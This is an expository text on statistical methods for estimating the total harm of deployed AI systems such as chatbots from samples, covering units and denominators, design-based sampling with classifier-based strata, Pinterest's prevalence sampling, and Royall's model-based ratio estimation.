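# Estimating the total harm of deployed AI systems from samples of their use

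## What a total is a total of: populations, units and harms

Estimating the total harm of a deployed AI system means working out how much harm it does across all of its use from a sample of that use. The problem arises for chatbots, image generators, self-driving cars and hiring software. Companies, regulators and researchers publish figures of this kind, such as the share of a chatbot's users who show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week, and most of these figures are scaled up from a sample.

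Statisticians justify scaling up from a sample to a total in two ways. Design-based estimation relies on the random procedure used to pick the sample. If every case had a known, non-zero chance of selection, probability theory gives the likely size of the error. Model-based estimation relies on an assumed relation between the examined cases and the rest. Both methods start from the same basic concepts.

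### Populations and totals

The population is the complete, finite set of things that a total is about, for example all conversations on one service in one week. Each thing in the set is a unit, which may be a message, a conversation, a user, an image or an incident. The frame is the list or log from which an analyst can actually draw units, and it may leave out part of the population. Prevalence is the share of units that have a given property. The population total is the sum of a quantity over every unit. When that quantity is 1 for a harmful unit and 0 for any other, the total is simply the number of harmful units, and

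total = population size × prevalence.

An analyst who knows the population size can estimate the total by multiplying that size by the prevalence estimated from a sample. This also multiplies any error in the prevalence, so in a population of a million, an error of 0.1 percentage points puts the total off by 1,000.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates a total for a harmless property, being unrelated to paid work. In late June 2025, people on the consumer plans of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, sent 2,627 million messages a day, an exact count. The researchers classified a random sample and estimated that 73% of messages, or about 1.9 billion a day, had nothing to do with paid work. The sampling frame was narrower than the population. It left out users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out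 users, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. These exclusions may matter little when separating work from non-work messages, but they could matter a good deal for a total of harmful conversations, because companies ban accounts for misuse.

Suppose a chatbot service handles 1,000,000 conversations in one week, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags 20,000 of them as possibly harmful.

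| | Conversations | Harmful | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Unflagged | 980,000 | 450 | 0.046% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,450 | 0.145% |

The true total is 1,450. The company knows from its logs how many conversations took place and how many the classifier flagged, but it could fill in the column of harmful ones only by judging every conversation correctly. Reporting the number of flags would overstate the total almost fourteenfold, and checking every flagged conversation but no others would miss 31% of the harmful ones.

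### Why people examine only a sample

Volume is one reason to estimate harm from samples. By July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million users were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. At ten seconds per message, reading one week's messages would take 50 million hours, or a week's full-time work for 1.25 million people.

To protect privacy, no one on that research team saw the content of users' messages. Software removed personal details, and language models then classified one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations.

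Expert judgement is also expensive. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the chatbot's responses, roughly one for every ten million messages that users sent in one week that July. These specialists agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

When harmful conversations are rare, a small sample is nearly useless for estimating their total. A reviewer who draws 1,000 conversations at random from the invented service can expect 1.45 harmful ones. Nearly a quarter of such samples will contain none, giving an estimate of zero. Each harmful conversation in the sample adds 1,000 to the estimate, so no sample of this size can produce a figure between 1,000 and 2,000.

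Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose reviewers read all million conversations and mark one in every thousand harmless ones as harmful. They would add about 999 false cases to the 1,450 real ones. OpenAI warns that, because the conversations it is estimating are so uncommon, small differences in how it measures them can change its reported numbers significantly.

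### The same harms in different units

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot every week. In one week they hold 5,000 conversations, which contain 50,000 chatbot replies. Ten of those replies are harmful, and they occur in five conversations held by four users.

| Unit | Harmful | All | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 10 | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| Conversation | 5 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| User, in one week | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

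Every row is correct, and the highest rate is twenty times the lowest.

Published figures also differ depending on whether they count users or messages. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its estimates for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. Its two figures on suicide can't be compared in this way because they use different definitions as well as different units. The figure for weekly users (0.15%) covers conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages (0.05%) also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

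A rate per user also depends on the length of the period. Suppose that in each week of the year, four users of the small chatbot receive a harmful reply. The number of people affected over the year is 4 (0.4% of users) if they are the same four every week, and 208 (20.8%) if they are four new people each week. The weekly counts are identical in both cases, so calculating the yearly figure requires a record of which users were affected. Weekly counts of harmful replies can simply be added, because each reply belongs to exactly one week, so ten a week makes 520 a year.

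Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimated how many conversations a year US users have with chatbots seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found no source for the number, so they applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to an estimate of weekly US users across all chatbots and summed over the months. This gave about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025. They concede that one user may have several such conversations and that a conversation running beyond a week may count more than once. The sum is closer to a count of user-weeks than of conversations, because a person who raises the subject in ten different weeks adds ten to it, while a person who raises it in five conversations on one day adds one.

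User counts are approximate. Chatterji and colleagues count accounts, which they expect to somewhat exceed the number of people because one person may have two. Incidents are an even less precise unit. Hoffmann (2025) notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that one entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built on news reports, may record a single event or a press account that covers many. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, and their software estimated that these entries contained between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

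Their remedy is to specify, before counting anything, who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. They accept that the same harm can raise several valid questions. An analyst who wants to know how often a chatbot misbehaves will reasonably pick a different unit from one who wants to know how many people it reaches.

### The denominator problem

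A rate needs a denominator, and outside the companies' own logs that number is often missing. The management scholar Michael Santoro (2026) named this problem in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. His numerator is the count of observed harms, and his denominator is the number of opportunities for those harms to occur. If reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, but people may also be reporting more, detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. The count alone is consistent with all of these explanations. Scaling a sample up to a total means multiplying the measured prevalence by the population size. That size is the same denominator, so even a well-measured prevalence yields no total when it is unknown.

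Santoro treats self-driving cars as the one field of AI where the problem largely does not exist, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. This works in California, where *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the state's records of autonomous miles to compute incidents per mile. His claim is too strong for the United States as a whole. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued by the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA notes that the manufacturers hold the mileage data.

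In April 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) asked the regulator to require monthly mileage by location. Its letter shows that the crash count, as well as the mileage, can be uncertain. In a study of the federal records, IIHS set aside 25% of the unique records it investigated because the incident had not happened on a public road, a person had been driving, or there had been no crash. It then dropped 78% of the remainder as less severe than the crashes human drivers usually report to the police, which left about one record in six. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing by miles supports a comparison only if geography, road type and operating conditions also match.

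Other fields lack even an agreed unit. For deepfakes, which are synthetic images, recordings or videos of real people, the denominator could be the number of files generated, the number of people who see them, or the number of settings in which a fake could do damage. No registry covers any of these. Abraham and colleagues instead used GitHub stars, the bookmarks that programmers give to software projects. They totaled the stars of eight leading deepfake projects, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. This measures programmers' interest in the tools, and the number of fakes could change without affecting it. In hiring, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the 500 largest US companies use software to track applicants, but nobody counts the individual decisions that AI shapes. Measures of overall AI use have similar problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper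 on insuring AI systems, combines active users, the volume of text that models process and customers' spending into one index, and acknowledges that each has its own coverage and biases.

Medicine has too many candidates, of which Santoro discusses three:

- The model inference is every output that an AI system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds, and current records cannot show which of them contributed to a patient's outcome.
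- The AI-assisted clinical decision is every documented case in which a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Hospitals could count these if electronic health records marked them, which most do not.
- The patient encounter involving AI is every encounter in which a system is active in any capacity. Existing data come closest to giving this number, but it puts trivial uses of AI on a level with decisive ones.

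A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 such encounters, 3,000 AI-assisted decisions, 200,000 inferences and ten adverse outcomes. Its adverse outcome rate is 1% per encounter, 0.33% per decision or 0.005% per inference. For Santoro, the choice of unit also implies a view of where responsibility lies.

### Four things that people call harm

A count of harms needs a definition of harm, but in published figures, the word or a similar term refers to at least four different things. A single case can include all of them, such as when a user tells a chatbot about chest pain.

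A sign of trouble in the user is anything the user writes or does that suggests distress, danger or bad intent. In this case, it is the description of the pain. OpenAI's percentages for psychosis, suicide and emotional attachment measure such signs, so they would be the same even if every ChatGPT reply had been faultless.

A bad response is an output that falls short of some standard for how the system should behave. Here, the chatbot replies that the pain is indigestion and can wait. OpenAI tracks such failures separately, as responses that do not fully comply with the behaviour its guidelines describe.

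Damage that occurred is an injury, loss or death that happened while the system was involved. For example, a user has a heart attack and reaches hospital too late. The federal crash reports record damage in this sense. A crash can qualify if automated driving was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it, and NHTSA does not require the system to have been at fault.

A system caused damage if the damage would not have happened had the system behaved differently or been absent, as when a user would have called an ambulance but for the chatbot's reply. Hoffmann calls something AI harm only if a "chain of harm" directly links it to the system's behaviour. Counting bad outcomes is not enough to show that the system caused them. Santoro says his own clinical rates would need a controlled comparison with unassisted care before anyone could attribute the bad outcomes to AI.

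These counts can differ in any direction. A user may ignore a bad reply and come to no harm, and a conversation in which no reviewer would find fault may still lead to harm. In the invented service with a million conversations, "harmful" means that the chatbot gave a bad response, so the 1,450 are conversations containing a bad response. The number of people harmed by those responses could be far smaller.

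## Design-based estimation: relying on how the sample was drawn

The company behind the invented chatbot service wants to know how many of its million conversations were harmful, and it can afford to have reviewers read 10,000 of them. Suppose the reviewers never make a mistake. Design-based estimation treats whether each conversation contains a bad response as fixed, and only the selection of conversations as random. If the random number generator had produced different numbers, the reviewers would have read different conversations and arrived at a different estimate of the total.

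In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) argued for this approach over purposive selection, in which investigators pick units that resemble the whole. The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample matched the country on seven known characteristics. The sample's averages for those seven agreed well with the census, but it often matched poorly on other characteristics. Neyman objected that the accuracy of such a sample depends on hypotheses that only an extensive inquiry could test. With random sampling, an analyst can limit in advance how often the method will err, "whatever the unknown properties of the population".

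### Dividing by the chance of selection

If the company samples 10,000 of its million conversations, each with the same chance, every conversation has an inclusion probability of 1 in 100, and each sampled one represents 100 conversations. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) gives a general rule that also works when the chances are unequal, which is to divide each sampled value by its inclusion probability and add up the results.

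estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, over the units in the sample

Here yᵢ is the value of unit i (1 for a harmful conversation, 0 for any other) and πᵢ is its inclusion probability. The unit's weight is 1/πᵢ.

This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over all the samples the procedure could produce equals the true total. Montaquila and Kalton, in *Sampling from Finite Populations*, give a short proof. Let Iᵢ be 1 if unit i enters the sample and 0 if it does not. The estimate is then a sum over the whole population:

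estimate = Σ Iᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ, over all units

Only the Iᵢ are random. Each equals 1 with probability πᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its average is πᵢ. Putting that average in place of Iᵢ gives

average estimate = Σ πᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ = Σ yᵢ = true total

For example, a harmful conversation with a one-in-ten chance of selection adds 10 to the estimate one time in ten and nothing the other nine times, so it adds 1 on average. The proof holds regardless of how many conversations are harmful or what the unread ones contain, but it requires every πᵢ to be above zero. A conversation that can never enter the sample adds nothing to any estimate, so the average estimate is too low by the amount of harm in such conversations.

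### How far one estimate can be off

The company draws only one sample, so it also needs to know how far a single estimate is likely to fall from the truth. The variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true total, and its square root is the standard error. For the Horvitz-Thompson estimator,

variance = Σᵢ yᵢ² (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢ yⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ)/(πᵢπⱼ), with j different from i

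where πᵢⱼ is the chance that units i and j both enter the sample. When the selection of one unit has no bearing on the selection of another, πᵢⱼ equals πᵢπⱼ and the double sum vanishes. In a simple random sample, where every set of 10,000 conversations is equally likely, the double sum is so close to zero that it barely matters here.

For a count of harmful conversations, harmless conversations add nothing to the remaining sum, and each harmful one adds slightly less than its weight. For the simple random sample, each of the 1,450 harmful conversations adds 99, giving a sum of 143,550. The standard error is the square root of that sum, just under 380.

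The sample will typically contain 14 or 15 harmful conversations, which gives an estimate of 1,400 or 1,500. About 70% of such samples give an estimate between 1,100 and 1,800. Halving the standard error would require reading four times as many conversations. The company does not know the true total, so it estimates the standard error from the sample too. If it finds k harmful conversations, the estimated standard error is about 100 × √k.

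The theory is easy to check on a population that has been fully measured. Gregoire, *Design-based and model-based inference in survey sampling* (1998), uses 336 yellow-poplar trees of known volume, most of them small and a few very large. Gregoire drew 25,000 simple random samples from these trees by computer. The variance of the resulting estimates was within 0.1% of the value given by the formula.

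A convenient sampling method can make the error hard to estimate even when the estimated total is unbiased. An analyst might start at a random place among the first hundred conversations in the log and take every hundredth one after it. Each conversation still has a 1-in-100 chance of selection, but two neighbours can never be selected together. For such pairs πᵢⱼ is zero, so no unbiased estimate of the variance exists. Practitioners commonly analyse these samples as if they came from a simpler design, which Valliant (2025), in *Some History of Using Models in Survey Sampling*, calls the "pretend it's something else" method. An unbiased estimator can also give an absurd result from a single sample when the weights are badly chosen, as in the statistician Debabrata Basu's story about weighing circus elephants.

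### Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately

A simple random sample ignores the classifier's flags, so reviewers spend 98% of their time on unflagged conversations, of which about one in 2,200 is harmful. In stratified sampling, the analyst divides the population into groups (strata), draws a separate random sample from each, estimates each stratum's total and adds the totals. The company can use the flagged and unflagged conversations as its two strata.

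Splitting the 10,000 readings in proportion to stratum size (200 flagged, 9,800 unflagged) barely reduces the standard error, to 374. Neyman showed that the best split gives each stratum a share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its values. For a yes-or-no property with prevalence p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20,000 | 980,000 |
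| Standard deviation | 0.218 | 0.0214 |
| Size × standard deviation | 4,359 | 20,995 |
| Conversations to read | 1,719 | 8,281 |
| Weight of each | 11.6 | 118 |
| Harmful ones expected in the sample | 86 | 3.8 |
| Contribution to the variance | 11,052 | 53,231 |

Each contribution is size² × p(1 − p) ÷ number read. The contributions add up to 64,283, and the standard error is the square root of that, about 254. Accounting for sampling without replacement would lower it to 251. A simple random sample would need about 22,500 conversations to be as precise.

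The harmful conversations that the classifier missed are 31% of all harmful conversations but account for 83% of the remaining variance. Reviewers can expect to find about four of them, and each one adds 118 to the estimated total. Paying extra to have all 20,000 flagged conversations read would eliminate the error from that stratum but still leave a standard error of 231. A better classifier would reduce the error more. If it flagged the same number of conversations but caught 90% of the harmful ones instead of 69%, the best split of 10,000 readings would have a standard error of 169.

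Leaving out the unflagged conversations altogether carries a risk that Neyman described for a survey of Polish workers. He advised against always skipping districts where workers made up only 5% of the population, because these districts could together contain as many workers as the industrial ones, and the workers' families could be quite different.

Oversampling flagged conversations too heavily also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the company samples each stratum in proportion to its prevalence, so that a flagged conversation is 109 times as likely to be sampled as an unflagged one. Reviewers then read 6,897 flagged and 3,103 unflagged conversations and find about 346 harmful ones, compared with 14 or 15 in the simple random sample. Yet the standard error is 380, the same as without the classifier, because the additional harmful conversations all come from the flagged stratum,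 which was already well measured, while each sampled harmful conversation that the classifier missed now has a weight of 316. The best design samples flagged conversations at only about ten times the rate of unflagged ones, roughly the square root of the ratio between the two prevalences.

The company can't calculate the best split without knowing the prevalences it is trying to estimate. Neyman proposed a preliminary inquiry to address this problem. The Polish survey covered 1,621 small census districts, and an introductory sample of 235 had tested how much they varied. A rough guess is often good enough. In the chatbot example, giving the flagged stratum anything from 10% to 30% of the readings keeps the standard error below 264. But a bad guess can be worse than no guess, as Neyman also warned. Giving the flagged stratum 90% of the readings would result in a standard error of 666.

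### When a sample finds few cases or none

Analysts usually use the standard error to calculate a confidence interval, which Neyman introduced in the same paper. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a rule that will miss the true value in at most a chosen share of samples, commonly 5%. The usual range is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works well when the estimates from different samples follow a bell curve, but they don't when samples contain only a handful of harmful conversations.

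A sample that happens to contain too few harmful conversations gives an estimated total that is too low and a standard error that is too small. The usual confidence interval therefore understates the harm more often than it overstates it. With a simple random sample of 10,000, the interval lies entirely below the true total in almost 5% of samples and entirely above it in less than 1%. Gregoire describes the same imbalance in populations where a few units have very large values.

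Exact intervals do not use the bell-curve approximation. The upper end is the highest prevalence at which 2.5% of samples would still have a count as low as the observed one, and the lower end is the lowest prevalence at which 2.5% of samples would have a count as high as the observed one. The results below are rounded.

| Harmful found in 10,000 | Estimate per million | Usual 95% interval | Exact 95% interval |
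|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 370 |
| 1 | 100 | −100 to 300 | 3 to 560 |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 790 | 110 to 1,020 |
| 14 | 1,400 | 670 to 2,130 | 770 to 2,350 |

Because counts are whole numbers, an exact interval cannot have an error rate of precisely 5% for every possible prevalence. Neyman's construction keeps the rate at or below 5%, which makes the intervals somewhat wide.

When reviewers find no cases, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the prevalence. If the true prevalence is p, the chance of seeing no case in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding no cases in 10,000 conversations is therefore compatible with a prevalence of about 300 per million, which would mean about 300 harmful conversations a week on a service with a million conversations a week. (The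 table's figure of 370 is higher because its interval allows only 2.5% for errors on that side.) This is weak assurance for a rare and serious harm. Lowering the limit to 1 per million would require a sample of three million conversations with no cases.

This problem can arise in the larger stratum of the stratified design. In about one sample in 45, reviewers will find no harmful conversations among the 8,281 unflagged ones. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 355 missed cases, when the true number is 450. A 95% limit will occasionally be too low, and the company could not tell from the sample that this one was.

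### Many conversations from one user

The company could instead sample users rather than individual conversations and read everything each user wrote, perhaps because reviewers need the history to judge a single exchange. The conversations then come in clusters. Someone who discusses self-harm once may well do so again, so a fifth conversation from the same person usually adds less information than one from somebody new.

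Neyman thought it much safer to sample 3,000 small units than 30 large ones covering the same share of the population. He compared sampling a few large units to staking £100 on a single even-chance bet, where the gambler cannot predict the result. A gambler who makes a hundred £1 bets instead can be fairly sure of gaining or losing no more than £15 or £20.

The design effect expresses the loss as a ratio: the variance under the actual design divided by the variance of a simple random sample with the same number of units. For clusters of equal size m,

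design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the units in one cluster are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than units picked at random and 1 when they are identical. Dividing the number of units by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise.

Suppose the million conversations come from 200,000 users with five each, and the company reads all 10,000 conversations of 2,000 randomly drawn users. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The standard error rises from 380 to 510, and the 10,000 conversations give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 5,600. If each user's conversations were either all harmful or all harmless, ρ would be 1, the standard error would be 851, and the effective sample size would be 2,000, the number of users drawn.

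None of this affects a simple random sample of conversations, however strongly harm clusters in a few users. The variance formula depends on the probability that two conversations are sampled together, and in a simple random sample that probability is the same for every pair, whoever wrote them. Gregoire corrects the same misunderstanding in ecology, where critics object to random sampling because neighbouring plots resemble each other. Classical theory requires the selections to be independent, but the values can be as similar as those of neighbouring plots.

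Users differ greatly in how much they write. If every user has the same chance of selection, reviewers can't predict how much they will have to read, and one very heavy user can dominate the estimate. Montaquila and Kalton describe the standard remedy, sampling with probability proportional to size. A user with 50 conversations gets ten times the chance of a user with five, and reviewers then read the same number of randomly chosen conversations from each selected user. Heavy users are more likely to be selected, but reviewers read a smaller share of their conversations. These two effects cancel out, so every conversation has the same inclusion probability.

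### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, samples content with unequal probabilities every day to measure harmful content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run for over a year and covers several of the company's content policies. It estimates the share of a day's views that went to violating content, so an item with a million views counts a million times as much as an item with one view.

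Every item j that received at least one view that day gets a sampling weight:

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

Cⱼ is the item's number of views, and sⱼ is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, and new items without a score receive the day's median score. Dividing wⱼ by the sum of all the weights gives pⱼ, the chance that any single draw picks item j.

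A platform with tens of millions of items a day also needs a sampling method that takes little computation. Pinterest's software gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −log(U)/wⱼ, and keeps the items with the smallest results. It needs only one pass through the log and doesn't have to store the whole list. This method never draws the same item twice, and Hartley and Rao (1962) showed in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement* that excluding repeats reduces the variance. The system also supports draws with repeats, which have simpler formulas.

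For such draws the counterpart of the Horvitz-Thompson rule is the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator: divide each drawn value by its draw probability p and average the results over all m draws. Pinterest applies it twice, once to the views of violating items and once to all views, and divides one by the other:

estimated prevalence = Σ (CⱼYⱼ/pⱼ) ÷ Σ (Cⱼ/pⱼ), over the draws

Yⱼ is 1 if item j violates the policy and 0 otherwise. A language model assigns these labels, and Dobi and colleagues treat its mistakes as a separate problem. A ratio of two unbiased estimates is biased, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

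The risk score does not affect the estimate on average. With both exponents at 1 and ε negligible, pⱼ is proportional to Cⱼsⱼ, so Cⱼ/pⱼ is proportional to 1/sⱼ. An item scored 0.8 is eight times as likely per view to enter the sample as one scored 0.1, but it counts one-eighth as much. Suppose there are four draws, two scored 0.8 and two scored 0.1, and the only violation is one of the high-scoring items. A quarter of the draws are violations, but the estimate is 1.25 ÷ (1.25 + 1.25 + 10 + 10), or 5.6%. If the risk model is poor, the system picks unhelpful items and the estimate becomes noisier, but dividing by pⱼ still corrects for the oversampling of high-scoring items.

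Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation with an artificial population of 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violations. They made the risk scores progressively worse at telling violations from other content and drew 500 samples of 10,000 items at each level. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the intervals became 27% wider with moderately degraded scores and 63% wider with badly degraded ones. Pinterest keeps its real prevalence figures confidential. In production, it runs the old and new scores side by side whenever it updates the risk model, and it reports modest changes in the width of the intervals and no shift in the estimates.

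The gains come from finding more violations for the same amount of labelling. Compared with sampling by views alone, adding the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Precision need not improve by the same factor. In the simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 almost quadrupled the share of violations and narrowed the interval by 46%. The three policy areas use between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, enough to detect typical changes of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average.

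Favoring high-scoring items too strongly eventually makes the estimate less precise, as happened with the flagged conversations. At γ = 4, a fifth of the simulated sample consisted of violations, yet the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because the estimate depended almost entirely on a few low-scoring items with huge weights.

Pinterest watches for this with an effective sample size calculated from the weights aⱼ = Cⱼ/pⱼ:

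effective sample size = (Σ aⱼ)² ÷ Σ aⱼ²

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of draws. If 99 items have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the sample of 100 has an effective size of about four. At γ = 4, the effective size fell to about 1% of the actual one. The formula ignores how many violations the sample contains, so when the researchers degraded the risk scores, the effective size hardly changed even though the intervals widened considerably. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also show the number of violations.

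### From platform content to chatbot logs

The method would also work for a chatbot service, but weighting by views would serve no purpose. One label on a popular Pinterest item applies to all its views, whereas a conversation usually has only one reader. The company could set Cⱼ to 1 and sample by risk score alone, or set it to the number of replies if it wanted the share of replies in harmful conversations. The flagged and unflagged strata are a crude version of the same idea, equivalent to a risk score with two values.

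Counting affected users is harder because one harmful conversation is enough to make a user count as affected. If a user has 20 conversations and one is harmful, a reviewer who reads five at random will miss it three times out of four and record the user as unaffected. Reading everything from each sampled user would correct this undercount, but dividing by inclusion probabilities would not, because it only corrects sums over conversations. Pinterest has the same difficulty with user reach, its term for the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item. Dobi and colleagues suggest drawing users first and then views within each user, and leave the details to future work. A similar undercount would occur if the company classified a conversation from one randomly chosen message, the procedure that Chatterji and colleagues used for a question about messages.

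The selection probabilities also cover only logged conversations, and no choice of weights can make up for the missing ones. Montaquila and Kalton note that compensating for gaps in the sampling frame requires outside information about the population. Valliant considers models unavoidable in practice because samplers cannot control nonresponse or gaps in coverage. To estimate a total for all conversations, an analyst has to assume something about the unlogged ones.

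## Model-based estimation: predicting the cases nobody looked at

In 1970 the statistician Richard Royall proposed treating the estimation of a total as a prediction problem. Once reviewers have read a sample of conversations, they know how many harmful ones it contains, so only the remainder is uncertain:

total = sum over the sampled units (known) + sum over all other units (to be predicted)

Design-based estimation connects the two sums through the random draw. Royall connected them through a superpopulation model, which treats the actual population's values as one outcome of a random process that could have produced others. In this model, the sample is fixed and whether each conversation turned out harmful is random, the reverse of design-based estimation. Brewer recalls in *The Third Controversy* that Royall's paper dealt with the same issues as Neyman's 1934 paper and drew the opposite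 conclusions.

### The ratio model

In a later survey, *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, Royall explains the method with a sample of 32 American hospitals. He knew how many beds each hospital had and how many patients it discharged in June 1968. Together they discharged 3.1 patients per bed, so he would predict about 1,240 discharges for another hospital with 400 beds. To estimate the total for all hospitals, he would multiply the number of beds in the unsampled hospitals by 3.1 and add the discharges counted in the 32.

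Let yᵢ be the number of discharges from hospital i and xᵢ its number of beds. The ratio model has three parts:

- The expected value of yᵢ is βxᵢ, with the same β for every hospital.
- The variance of yᵢ is σ²xᵢ, so large hospitals stray further from their expected value than small ones.
- The deviations of different hospitals are uncorrelated.

The estimator that goes with it is

estimated total = Σ yᵢ (sampled units) + b × Σ xᵢ (unsampled units)

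where b is the sum of the sampled y values divided by the sum of the sampled x values, here 3.1.

Under the model this is the best linear unbiased estimator. "Linear" means that it is a weighted sum of the sampled values, and "unbiased" that its error averages zero over all the outcomes the model could produce. "Best" means that no other estimator of this kind has a smaller error variance, which is

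error variance = σ² × (x total of unsampled units) × (x total of all units) ÷ (x total of sampled units)

These properties hold for the actual sample, not only on average over possible samples. But they depend on the model. Royall would not use the figure of 3.1 if the unsampled hospitals were in France, because he would have no reason to expect the same β there. He adds that this would be true even if a random draw had left out exactly the French hospitals.

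The variance formula also shows that the error is smallest when the sampled units have the largest x values, so the ideal sample under the model consists of only the biggest hospitals. Royall at first recommended such samples but had withdrawn the advice by 1973. Brewer considers choosing them "asking for trouble" unless β is nearly constant across hospitals of all sizes.

Statisticians still sample only the largest units when the omitted units add little to the total. Valliant (2022), in *The Evolution of the Use of Models in Survey Sampling*, gives the example of the US government's monthly natural gas report, which uses a sample of about 220 large companies that produce 85% to 90% of the gas in the 48 contiguous states. If the prediction for the other companies were wrong by 20%, the total would be off by only 2% to 3%.

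### Reading only the flagged conversations

An analyst at the invented chatbot service does something similar. Reviewers read a random 10,000 of the 20,000 flagged conversations, and the analyst assumes that the 980,000 unflagged ones are harmless. This is the ratio model with x equal to 1 for a flagged conversation and 0 for an unflagged one, so an unflagged conversation has an expected harm and a variance of zero. This sample also gives the lowest variance under the formula, because the flagged conversations have the largest x.

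The reviewers find 500 harmful conversations, so b is 0.05. The analyst predicts another 500 among the 10,000 unread flagged conversations and none among the unflagged ones, for a total of 1,000. With σ² equal to 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, the error variance is

0.0475 × 10,000 × 20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 950

The model's 95% interval is 1,000 plus or minus about 60, which excludes the true total of 1,450. Its standard error is about 31, compared with about 250 for the best stratified sample of the same size, so the model seems to have made the estimate eight times as precise, even though the estimate is 450 too low.

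The reviewers cannot detect the error from the conversations they read. All 450 missing cases are in the unflagged stratum, which nobody sampled, so the results would look the same whether that stratum contained no harmful conversations or 45,000. Reading the other 10,000 flagged conversations would only shrink the interval to zero width around the wrong answer. The gas statisticians can judge how much their sample omits because they know roughly how much gas the other companies produce, but the chatbot company has no such figure for the harm in its unflagged conversations.

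Royall did not expect any model to be exactly true, and he studied such errors by changing the model and working out the consequences. Suppose the expected value of yᵢ is really α + βxᵢ, so that a unit with an x of zero still has some expected harm. The average error of the ratio estimator is then

bias = N × α × (x̄ − x̄ₛ) ÷ x̄ₛ

where N is the population size, x̄ the average of x in the population and x̄ₛ its average in the sample. In the chatbot example α is 450/980,000, x̄ is 0.02 and x̄ₛ is 1, and the formula gives −450. An analyst can use it to see how much a given α would matter, but estimating α requires reading unflagged conversations.

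The bias disappears when x̄ₛ equals x̄. Royall called such a sample balanced, and after 1973 he advised taking balanced samples instead of the largest units. A sample that also matches the population's average of x² protects against a curved relation, and so on for higher powers. In the chatbot example, a balanced sample of 10,000 has the proportional split of 200 flagged and 9,800 unflagged conversations, and its standard error is 374 instead of 31. Chambers (2003), in *Which Sample Survey Strategy?*, compares this loss of precision to an insurance premium, which rises with the number of unpleasant events the policy covers. Some protection is usually worthwhile, since Hansen, Madow and Tepping showed in 1983 that a departure from the ratio model too small for most checks to detect can still distort the estimate substantially.

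### When selection depends on harm

Prediction from a sample also requires that selection be unrelated to harm once the model's variables are taken into account. Among units with the same x, harmful ones must be neither more nor less likely than harmless ones to enter the sample:

P(sampled, given x and y) = P(sampled, given x)

Chambers calls this uninformative sampling. The analyst who read only flagged conversations met the condition, because the reviewers read a random selection of them. The mistake was in the prediction for unflagged conversations. An analyst can also have a correct model but a sample that violates the condition.

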